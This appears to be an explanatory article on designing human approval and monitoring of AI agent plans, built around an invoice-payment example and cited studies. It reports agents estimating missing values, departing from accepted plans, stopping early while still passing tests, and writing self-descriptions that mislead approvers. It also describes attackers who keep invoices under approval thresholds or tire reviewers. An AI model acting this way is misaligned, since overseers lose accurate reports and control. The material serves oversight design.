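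They compared LivePlan with two methods in which another model judges the run. One writes a whole new plan after reading a previous attempt, and the other gives advice every five steps. The table shows the share of bugs fixed on a difficult benchmark:

| Model | No monitor | New plan | Advice every five steps | LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 18.8% | 28.8% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 18.2% | 26.1% | 28.4% |
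| MiniMax M2.5 | 52.5% | 50.4% | 54.5% | 58.0% |

The new plan made two of the three agents worse. In one case, it sent an agent to edit a file that didn't exist, although the agent had fixed the bug without the new plan. The researchers argue that a model asked to find and correct problems tends to report problems even when the run is going well. The table measures fixed bugs rather than false alarms, but it suggests that unnecessary intervention can do harm.

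LivePlan lets a blocked action through after a set number of consecutive attempts, to keep the agent from getting stuck. It is not designed to enforce an approval. Payment software must keep blocking the action however many times the agent attempts it.

Fixed rules also miss departures that nobody described in advance, and models aren't yet a reliable substitute. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) changed software so that it violated its written requirements but still passed its existing tests. For example, a program that should count only exact answers might accept similar ones. They asked eight models to find 500 such changes. Even with a tool that organised the evidence, no model scored above 0.73 out of 1 on any measure.

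The software should stop at points chosen by how much harm each kind of mistake would do. An unnecessary question about a payment takes the user a minute, but a missed diversion could cost €2,150. Fixed rules should therefore block any payment that departs from the approval. A model can also flag less obvious problems, but a payment shouldn't be treated as approved just because the model found none.

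### When a new plan needs a new approval

Replanning doesn't always require another approval. If the invoice system returns an error, the agent can search again by supplier number because the original approval already allows it to search for Northwind's invoices. But if the agent decides to pay by company card because the bank's service is down, it needs a new approval, even though only one step has changed.

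A new plan needs approval if it includes any action that the existing grant doesn't cover, or if it removes a protection the user relied on. For example, an agent that skips the register lookup and reuses the account from last month's payment has removed a safeguard, even though it has added no new tool or payee.

The new plan also has to account for what the agent has already done. After the three Northwind payments, only €630 of the original budget remains. If the software reset the budget for the revised plan, the agent could spend another €5,000. The payment count and the record of paid deliveries must carry over too. Any request for a new approval should list the completed payments, since the user can no longer refuse them.

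## Showing a plan with unknown values to the person who approves it

Software can enforce limits and source rules that the user has never seen, but the user can't judge whether they are right unless the approval screen shows them. This matters most when a plan leaves values blank, because the user then has little else to judge.

### A weak screen and a sound one

Suppose the agent asks for approval at 9:00, before it has read any Northwind invoices. A weak screen might look like this:

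```
APPROVE THIS PLAN?

1. List the open invoices from Northwind Paper
2. Read each invoice
3. Look up the supplier
4. Pay each invoice
5. Email the receipts
6. Archive the invoices

All payments will go to the supplier's verified account.

[Approve]  [Reject]
```

The six steps are accurate, but the plan doesn't show that the amounts and the account are still unknown, or how much the agent may spend. The sentence about a verified account is the agent's assurance. Nobody has verified an account, because the agent hasn't looked one up yet.

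A sound screen covers the same plan with the limits from the Northwind envelope:

```
PAY NORTHWIND PAPER UP TO €5,000 TODAY

You asked: "Pay the open invoices from Northwind Paper
and email the receipts."

NOT KNOWN YET   WHERE IT WILL COME FROM       LIMIT
Invoices        Invoice system, open at 9:00  4 payments, 1 per delivery
Amounts         Full amount due on invoice    €2,500 each, €5,000 in all
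Bank account    Northwind's register entry    No other source
Email address   You, before any payment       1 address
Receipts        The bank, after each payment  1 per payment

AT WORST
€5,000 goes to the wrong account because the register is wrong.
You may not get it back.

NOT CHECKED
Whether anyone has agreed to hold back a payment to Northwind.

THE AGENT WILL STOP AND ASK YOU IF
- the invoices exceed any of these limits
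- the register's account differs from the one last paid
- a value is missing from its source
- two invoices bill for the same delivery
- it needs to make any other payment, email or change

This permission ends at 17:00 today.

[Approve]  [Change limits]  [Read invoices first]  [Reject]
[Show the six steps]
```

The table lists each unknown argument with its source and limit. Payment companies already use part of this approach when a customer approves payments whose amounts aren't yet known. Open Banking's *Variable Recurring Payments*, which sets out UK guidelines, requires a payment service to let the customer set or amend terms such as a maximum per payment, a maximum per month and an expiry date. A sample screen in Payments NZ's *Establishing an Enduring Payment Consent* shows the merchant, a start date, a maximum per transaction and a frequency. The Northwind screen also needs a source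 for the account number, because a limit on the amount doesn't control who receives the money.

Software should calculate the worst outcome so the user doesn't have to combine the limits. The screen should also show how that outcome could happen, so a user who knows the register is unreliable can ask to see the account first. The "Read invoices first" button does this by running only the reading steps and then requesting approval again with the real values.

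The list of stopping points shows the user which unexpected results the agent will report. *Let the Agent Do It?*, the study of software practitioners, recommends that permission boundaries stay in place when an agent changes its plan. The limits on this screen should therefore apply to any new steps as well as the original six.

Emails are harder to show in advance. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, nearly all participants were dissatisfied with a task in which the agent sent an email without showing it first. The study also notes that previewing every step may be impossible when actions depend on earlier results. For the receipts, the screen could show the message with its blanks marked, such as "Attached is the receipt for invoice [number]", and let the user decide whether that is enough to approve it.

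### Producing the screen from the enforced terms

If the agent writes the approval screen, the screen can misstate the grant. It might show a limit of €2,500 while the payment software accepts €25,000. Ordinary software should therefore produce the screen from the same terms that it will enforce. AP2, the payment protocol, similarly requires a "trusted surface", a secure interface separate from the agent that shows the user the contents of a mandate.

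Kodathala and colleagues tested how much it matters who or what wrote the text that a language model sees when it acts as an approver. They asked 15 models from nine vendors to approve or refuse 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that looked slightly suspicious. Each model saw either the agent's description of the action or an approval card that software had produced from the actual tool call. The models refused 30% of the harmful requests when they saw the agent's description and 98% when they saw the card.

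The card also led the models to refuse 16% of the harmless requests, none of which they had refused when they relied on the agent's description. Most of these refusals occurred because the researchers' test used placeholder text for the contents of messages, and the card showed it. The models gave this as a reason in 88 of the 103 refusals, for example because the agent seemed about to send a placeholder instead of a report. Without those 88, the refusal rate would have been about 2%.

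Every approver in the test was a language model, so it provides no evidence about how people would respond. The test also used complete calls, whereas the Northwind screen appears before the payment calls exist. The placeholder problem is still relevant, because a plan with unknown values does contain placeholders. An approver who sees `#4.receipt` might think the agent will send that text to Northwind, so "The bank's receipt, after each payment" is clearer.

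The agent's own explanation can mislead an approver even when the card is accurate. Kodathala and colleagues also simulated an approver who believed whatever the agent wrote. For that approver, the card was safer than the agent's description only after the researchers removed the agent's explanation from the card. Removing it made almost no difference to the 15 models. If designers include the explanation at all, they should keep it closed by default and label it as the agent's.

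### Whether people decide better when they see more

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested approval screens with people. In one scenario, a user lets an agent send an auditor only the totals from some supplier invoices. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file. The recipient is correct, but the agent built the file from the full invoice records, so the user should refuse.

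The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four screens and had each person decide on 12 requests, half of them unsafe:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| User's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
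| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen showed the user's restriction in the user's own words and, above the buttons, a description of what the action would do, given the earlier steps. For the auditor's file, the description explained that the attachment contained data from the full invoice records. Participants could open the record of each step that supported this description.

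Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. Organising the same facts differently may have helped too, but the estimated reduction of 7.9 percentage points has a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When violations depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests on each of the last two screens.

Participants may have been unusually alert because half the requests were unsafe. They also judged single actions whose values were already known, and the stated consequences were always correct. In a separate test without participants, the software that finds these consequences detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and reported six as "unknown" because its records were incomplete. Hossain and colleagues recommend showing such gaps to the reviewer instead of treating them as safe. The Northwind screen does this by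 listing what nobody has checked.

### How developers review plans

The interviews by Felder and colleagues suggest that many people won't read a long plan carefully, however complete it is. Six of the ten practitioners skimmed plans, limited their reading time or moved through the review quickly. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could reverse the work or expected to inspect the code later. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. A user approving payments can't rely on later inspection in the same way, because the money will already be gone.

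The practitioners also described plans with hidden premises. They often checked whether the agent had understood the request, but not whether its proposal would work. One said their main blind spot was "whether the right context was set". They didn't assume the agent would follow an accepted plan, either. One had seen an agent explain the requirements correctly and then leave some of them out.

Felder and colleagues built Waypoint, a system for reviewing coding plans, in response. Each assumption in a Waypoint plan carries a label for the evidence behind it. In a payment plan, the labels might work like this:

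| Evidence | Northwind assumption |
|---|---|
| The agent has seen it | The invoice system has a separate field for the amount due |
| A named source claims it | According to the purchasing department, the register is up to date |
| A later step will check it | Northwind has an entry in the register |
| None | Nobody has agreed to hold back a payment; if this is wrong, the company may pay a disputed invoice |

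A plan also lists what the agent inspected and what it couldn't reach. Technical details stay hidden until the reviewer opens them. Reviewers can reject an assumption or comment on it, but they don't have to confirm each one, because they could start clicking without thinking.

### The Waypoint study

Sixteen developers then each planned two new features for a bookmark manager, one with Waypoint and the other with the ordinary plan mode of their coding agent. Eight used Claude Code and eight used OpenAI's Codex. Afterwards, Felder and colleagues had the agents carry out all 32 accepted plans without human help.

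| Measure | Waypoint | Ordinary plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing and revising | 18.0 minutes | 8.2 minutes |
| Feeling of control (1 to 5) | 4.13 | 3.25 |
| Ability to judge the plan's assumptions (1 to 5) | 3.81 | 3.13 |
| Willingness to let the agent carry out the plan (1 to 5) | 3.88 | 3.38 |
| Developers' commitments followed in the work | 31 of 33 | 11 of 18 |

The times include the agent's revisions. The developers asked for 21 rounds of revision with each system, so extra rounds don't explain the difference in time. With Waypoint, they requested tests or evidence 20 times, compared with 6 with the other system, and corrected what the software should do 15 times, compared with 7. Still, in seven of the 32 sessions, developers asked no questions and requested no changes.

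Waypoint did not significantly improve the developers' scores on a comprehension quiz or their ratings of how well they understood the plan, though 15 of the 16 said it gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do. The quiz had only three questions, two of them about the existing code, so it may have missed a real improvement. The study also didn't test whether developers got better at spotting bad plans, which matters if a screen makes people more willing to approve.

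The last row of the table counts requests that a developer had added to the accepted plan and that the researchers could trace in the finished work. The difference doesn't show that a better screen makes agents follow plans more closely, because Waypoint also instructs the agent to run the planned checks and record the results. Such instructions might have prevented six of the seven missed commitments under the ordinary plan modes, which concerned tests, final checks or delivering the work in stages. The commitments also differed in number and kind, and Felder and colleagues warn that their results apply to Waypoint as a whole, not to any single feature.

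Even with Waypoint, one agent used a method that the accepted plan had explicitly ruled out. With an ordinary plan mode, another agent stopped after the server code without making the planned web and mobile changes, but its work passed every test of the requested feature. For Northwind, the payment software has to enforce what the screen shows, and the final report should state which steps the agent completed.

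Carrying out a Waypoint plan took 21.7 minutes and cost $4.15 on average, compared with 15.0 minutes and $3.29 without Waypoint. One developer said they would use Waypoint for a new feature but the ordinary plan mode for a small bug. A company could likewise reserve the full approval screen for plans that spend money.

### Faster checking and misplaced confidence

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger reason for caution. It reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent. In the last two studies, participants judged finished answers rather than approving plans.

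In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. A payment agent could also estimate a missing value, which is why a missing value on the Northwind screen is a reason to stop.

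The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the steps and 65% when shown a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the designs, so these figures are only suggestive. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. An approver could easily make the same mistake with the weak Northwind screen, which shows only six reasonable steps and the agent's assurance about the account.

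For the third study, the researchers combined requirements, assumptions and links to the evidence in one display and compared it with the original:

| Measure | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Time to judge a wrong answer correctly | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The study was small, and the intervals for accuracy and time are both consistent with no effect. The interval for people's confidence only just rules that out. Still, the new display may have made people more confident when they were wrong without making them noticeably more accurate.

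Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that green check marks contributed to this. They had prepared the display by hand from the agent's own report, so a requirement got a check mark whenever the agent claimed to have met it, even if it hadn't. On a payment screen, a check mark should appear only after ordinary software has made a comparison, and the screen should show what was compared. "Matches the account in the register" is accurate, but "Account verified" could lead the user to think that someone has confirmed the account with Northwind.

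A company can test its own approval screen by inserting errors into practice requests and counting how many people notice them. For example, it could name the invoice as the source of the bank account, or set the total at €50,000. Asking people whether they feel in control wouldn't show whether they notice such errors.

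## Choosing a method for each step

The designer of an approval screen first has to decide which steps the agent must ask about and which it can run within limits. Most plans need both, because a wrong payment does much more harm than a wrongly archived invoice.

### Five questions about a step

The designer can ask these questions about each dependent step:

1. Can the agent undo the step? If it can restore everything before anyone relies on the change, let it run within an envelope.
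2. Who can influence the source of the value? If outsiders can, take the value from a better record or show it to the user first.
3. How widely may the value vary? If only a few values are legitimate, list them.
4. Can limits exclude the bad outcomes? If the worst permitted outcome is acceptable, use an envelope. If not, ask again once the value is known.
5. Would the user notice a wrong value? If not, have software compare it with a second record and point out any difference. If there is no second record, leave the step to a person.

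Whatever the answers, the software should halt if a call falls outside the approval or a fact the plan relied on has changed. This is rarely enough by itself, because a wrong value that fits the plan won't trigger a halt.

An undo command alone doesn't answer question 1. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent can write it back without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. Even then, undoing can do damage. In all eight of their tests, restoring a saved copy of a file erased a later edit.

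They sort actions into five classes, each with a default:

| Class | Default |
|---|---|
| No effect | Act |
| Restorable | Act, then notify |
| Compensable at a known, bounded cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| Hard to recover without a person or an outside process | Ask each time |
| Irreversible | Never act autonomously |

These classes don't measure how much harm an action does. Emailing a receipt to Northwind is classed as irreversible because the scheme puts any intended disclosure to an outsider in that class. Overpaying Northwind is classed only as hard to recover from, since the supplier can return the money. If supervision depended on class alone, the agent would need more of it to email receipts than to make payments. Waghmare and Sufi say that reversibility doesn't replace an assessment of severity.

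The classes also don't reduce the number of requests compared with a simple rule based on whether a tool reads or writes. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs without attacks and found that asking about the last three classes would have produced 1,904 requests, against 1,895 under the simple rule.

### When a question is worth its cost

To take account of the size of the loss, the designer can compare what a question saves with what it costs. The following rule is a simplification devised here, not a published result, and its figures are invented. Ask again when:

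```
p × d × L > c
```

- **p:** the chance that the value is wrong.
- **d:** the chance that the user notices a wrong value.
- **L:** the loss if the agent uses a wrong value.
- **c:** the cost of asking.

The company pays c every time the agent asks, but it avoids the loss only when the value is wrong and the user notices, which happens with probability p × d.

A question that takes 40 seconds of an employee's time at €60 an hour costs €0.67. If 0.5% of values are wrong and the user notices 60% of those (d = 0.6), asking saves money on average when a wrong value would cost more than €0.67 ÷ (0.005 × 0.6), or about €222. If fatigue reduces d to 0.1, the threshold rises to about €1,333.

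The invented answering time and values of d are close to what researchers have measured. Participants in the study by Hossain and colleagues took a median of 16 to 39 seconds and refused 45% to 76% of unsafe requests, depending on the screen. Anthropic's testers refused about 14% of planted dangerous commands, which puts their d closer to 0.1.

The idea behind the rule is old. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the choice between asking and acting to work from 1956 and 1966 on the value of information. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a similar comparison for agents that need to know what a user wants. They weigh the expected gain from a question against the effort of answering it. When approving a plan, the user has to catch a mistake, so the rule also needs d.

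Participants in the same study also refused 8% to 14% of good requests. If the user wrongly refuses one in ten correct payments and each wrong refusal costs €5 in delay, the €222 threshold rises to about €388.

Asking a reviewer a question can also make their later answers worse. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action until the number of requests reaches a set capacity. Each request beyond that lowers the chance of catching one by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 requests, the best policy sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while sending every action let 57% through. Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue rather than measuring it in people.

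There is good reason not to ask about archiving in the Northwind run. If that unnecessary question lowered d by 0.02 for all three payments, it would cost another 0.005 × 0.02 × €4,370, or €0.44.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats p as a frequency, like the share of scans a model misreads, but attackers choose their values deliberately. If they know the software asks for approval above €222, they can send an invoice for €220. They can also tire the reviewer with harmless actions first. In Turan's simulation, a malicious action that followed 50 harmless ones got past the reviewer 40% of the time when the software asked for approval of 88% of routine actions, and never when it asked for approval of 26%. For any value that an outsider can influence, the designer should ignore p and judge the envelope by the worst outcome it permits.

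Errors can be linked, as in the three Northwind payments, which all use the same account. If that account is wrong, the company could lose €4,370. With d at 0.1, the payments of €1,240 and €980 fall below the €1,333 threshold, so neither justifies a separate question. A single question about all three payments is justified even if it takes the user two minutes, because it saves €2.19 on average and the user's time costs €2.

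Some losses, such as the harm from sending Northwind another supplier's receipt, have no obvious price. Zhou and Zhang point out that a refund can't reverse a disclosure. If a designer can't put a figure on L, the company should set a policy on which disclosures the agent must always ask about.

The rule also covers only one question at a time, although one person may supervise several agents. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model this situation with separate penalties for interrupting the person, getting an answer and keeping each task waiting. They prove that no ranking that scores each task separately is always optimal. They also show that an agent with other work to do may do better to ask early, since the person can answer while it continues. The Northwind agent could ask for the receipt address before reading the invoices, but this would interrupt the user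 twice instead of once.

### The procedure applied to the Northwind plan

| Step | Can the agent undo it? | Who can influence the source? | How far can the value vary? | Can limits exclude bad outcomes? | Would the user notice an error? | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List invoices | Nothing to undo | Nobody; the plan fixes the supplier | Not at all | Yes | Yes | Run as approved |
| 2. Read invoices | Nothing to undo, if they stay inside the company | Staff who file invoices | Number of invoices | Yes: only listed IDs | Perhaps | Envelope |
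| 3. Look up supplier | Nothing to undo | Nobody; the plan fixes the supplier | Not at all | Yes | Yes | Run as approved; halt without an exact match |
| 4. Pay: account | No | Staff who edit the register | One account | Only if the register is right | Not without help | Source rule; compare with last payment; ask once for all payments |
| 4. Pay: amount | Only with Northwind's help | Anyone who can send an invoice | Widely | Partly | If it is unusual | Envelope; show in the same request |
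| 5. Email: address | No | The user | One address | Yes, once confirmed | Yes | Ask in the same request |
| 5. Email: receipt | No | The bank | One file per payment | Yes: only the file from step 4 | Not without opening it | Envelope |
| 6. Archive | Yes | The bank's payment result | Paid invoices only | Yes | Usually | Envelope; halt if payment failed |

The agent therefore reads first and makes one request covering the three payments and the email address. The receipts and the archiving then run within limits.

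The next table compares this combination with each method used alone. The envelope has the limits from the earlier example, and the version that relies on halts has no limits on money.

| Method | Requests in a normal run | Worst permitted outcome | Unfinished work | If the register is corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before each payment and email | 7, including the plan | Whatever the user approves by mistake | The run waits for each answer; a refusal may leave some invoices paid and others open | The user sees the wrong account but may not notice |
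| Envelope | 1 | €5,000 to the wrong account | Any payment over a limit | The agent pays the thief, up to the limit |
| Halt on departure from the plan | 1, plus 1 per halt | No maximum | Depends on where the run stops | The agent pays, because the lookup ran as planned |
| Combination | 1 | €4,370 to an account the user has seen | Little, because most problems appear before the first payment | The run halts if the account differs from the one last paid |

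The combination works well here because the agent can learn the amounts without changing anything. If the agent could learn an amount only after taking an irreversible step, the user would have to either answer another approval request or approve wider limits in advance.

### Changing one fact at a time

**Irreversible payments.** Suppose the agent misreads the €980 invoice as €1,480, which is still within both money limits. If Northwind refunds the extra €500, the company loses perhaps half an hour of staff time, or €30. That loss is too small to justify a separate question, so the request includes the amount only because the user is already looking at the payments. If nobody can reverse the payment and Northwind gives no refunds, the company loses €500, which is enough to justify a question. The request should then show each amount next to the price on the purchase order, so that a misreading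 is easier to notice.

Suppose any employee can edit the register, the account has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a user checking the last four digits would notice the error one time in ten. Asking the user saves about €22 on average, so the rule recommends it. But the expected loss from errors the user misses is still about €197 (0.05 × 0.9 × €4,370). Because the rule only compares asking with not asking, it can recommend asking even when both options are too dangerous.

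The company needs a better source, such as the account it last paid successfully or a phone call to a number it already had. A mismatch should halt every payment to Northwind. If the company has no independent way to check the account, the agent should only prepare the payments, and a person should verify the account before sending them.

Suppose Northwind has 300 open invoices of the same average size, about €1,457. Asking the user about each one separately would take 3 hours and 20 minutes and cost €200. The user would also get worse at answering. If d fell to 0.05, about the rate for Anthropic's testers late in a session, the threshold would be €2,667, which is above the €2,500 limit, so no single payment would justify its own question.

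A single list of 300 payments isn't much better, since the user may look only at the total. Software can compare each invoice with its purchase order and delivery record. If 285 match, the agent can pay those within an envelope that requires the exact price on the order and allows one payment per delivery. It asks the user about the other 15, which takes about ten minutes. If 100 fail to match, the agent should halt the whole run, because something is probably wrong with the records. Someone should also confirm the account that would receive about €437,000 before the first payment.

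A fixed allowance of questions may help an agent choose what to ask about. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) compared agents with this allowance to agents that asked whenever the expected gain passed a threshold. At equal expected burden on users, the agents with an allowance scored 3.0 to 4.2 points higher on the paper's reward measure. However, those questions were about what users needed. A payment agent that runs out of questions must hold the remaining payments.

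### Measures to watch in use

A company can replace the invented figures with its own records. Three measures are easy to collect:

| Measure | If it is high | If it is low |
|---|---|---|
| Unused room in the limits | The limits permit more than the work needs | Ordinary invoices may soon cause halts |
| Share of halts later approved | The check may be stopping normal work | The check is finding real problems, or users refuse too readily |
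| Share of re-approvals refused | The agent or its sources often supply bad values | The values are good, or nobody is reading the requests |

The Northwind run left €630 of its €5,000 budget unused, or about 13%. One run is little evidence that a budget is too high, but a company that regularly leaves half its budget unused could lower it. Zhou and Zhang also suggest measuring how often a system wrongly refuses permitted plans and how often it interrupts users.

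A halt can be correct even if the user later approves the step. For example, the software is right to stop at the budget limit even if the user then approves the extra €900 invoice.

A falling refusal rate may mean that the agents' work has improved or that reviewers are paying less attention. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Yu and colleagues think declining attention explains this pattern better than improved code does. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because requests waited longer in the queue. A company should therefore measure how long the user has a request open rather than how long the answer takes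 to arrive.

Planted errors test more directly whether reviewers are checking what they approve. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose occasionally showing reviewers a wrong action and blocking it before it takes effect. They would combine the results with approval times, edit rates and rejection rates. If the records show reflexive approval, they would classify the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest. They also call for safeguards against using such tests to punish reviewers.

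The share of re-approvals that users refuse for a good reason estimates p × d. If it is 0.3%, asking is worthwhile above €222, whether errors are rare and users alert or errors are common and users inattentive. Tests with planted errors can distinguish these cases, provided the planted errors are about as noticeable as real ones. If users catch 60% of them, about 0.5% of values are wrong and 0.2% get through. If users catch only 10%, about 3% are wrong and 2.7% get through, and the company should fix the source or the screen before letting the agent make more payments.
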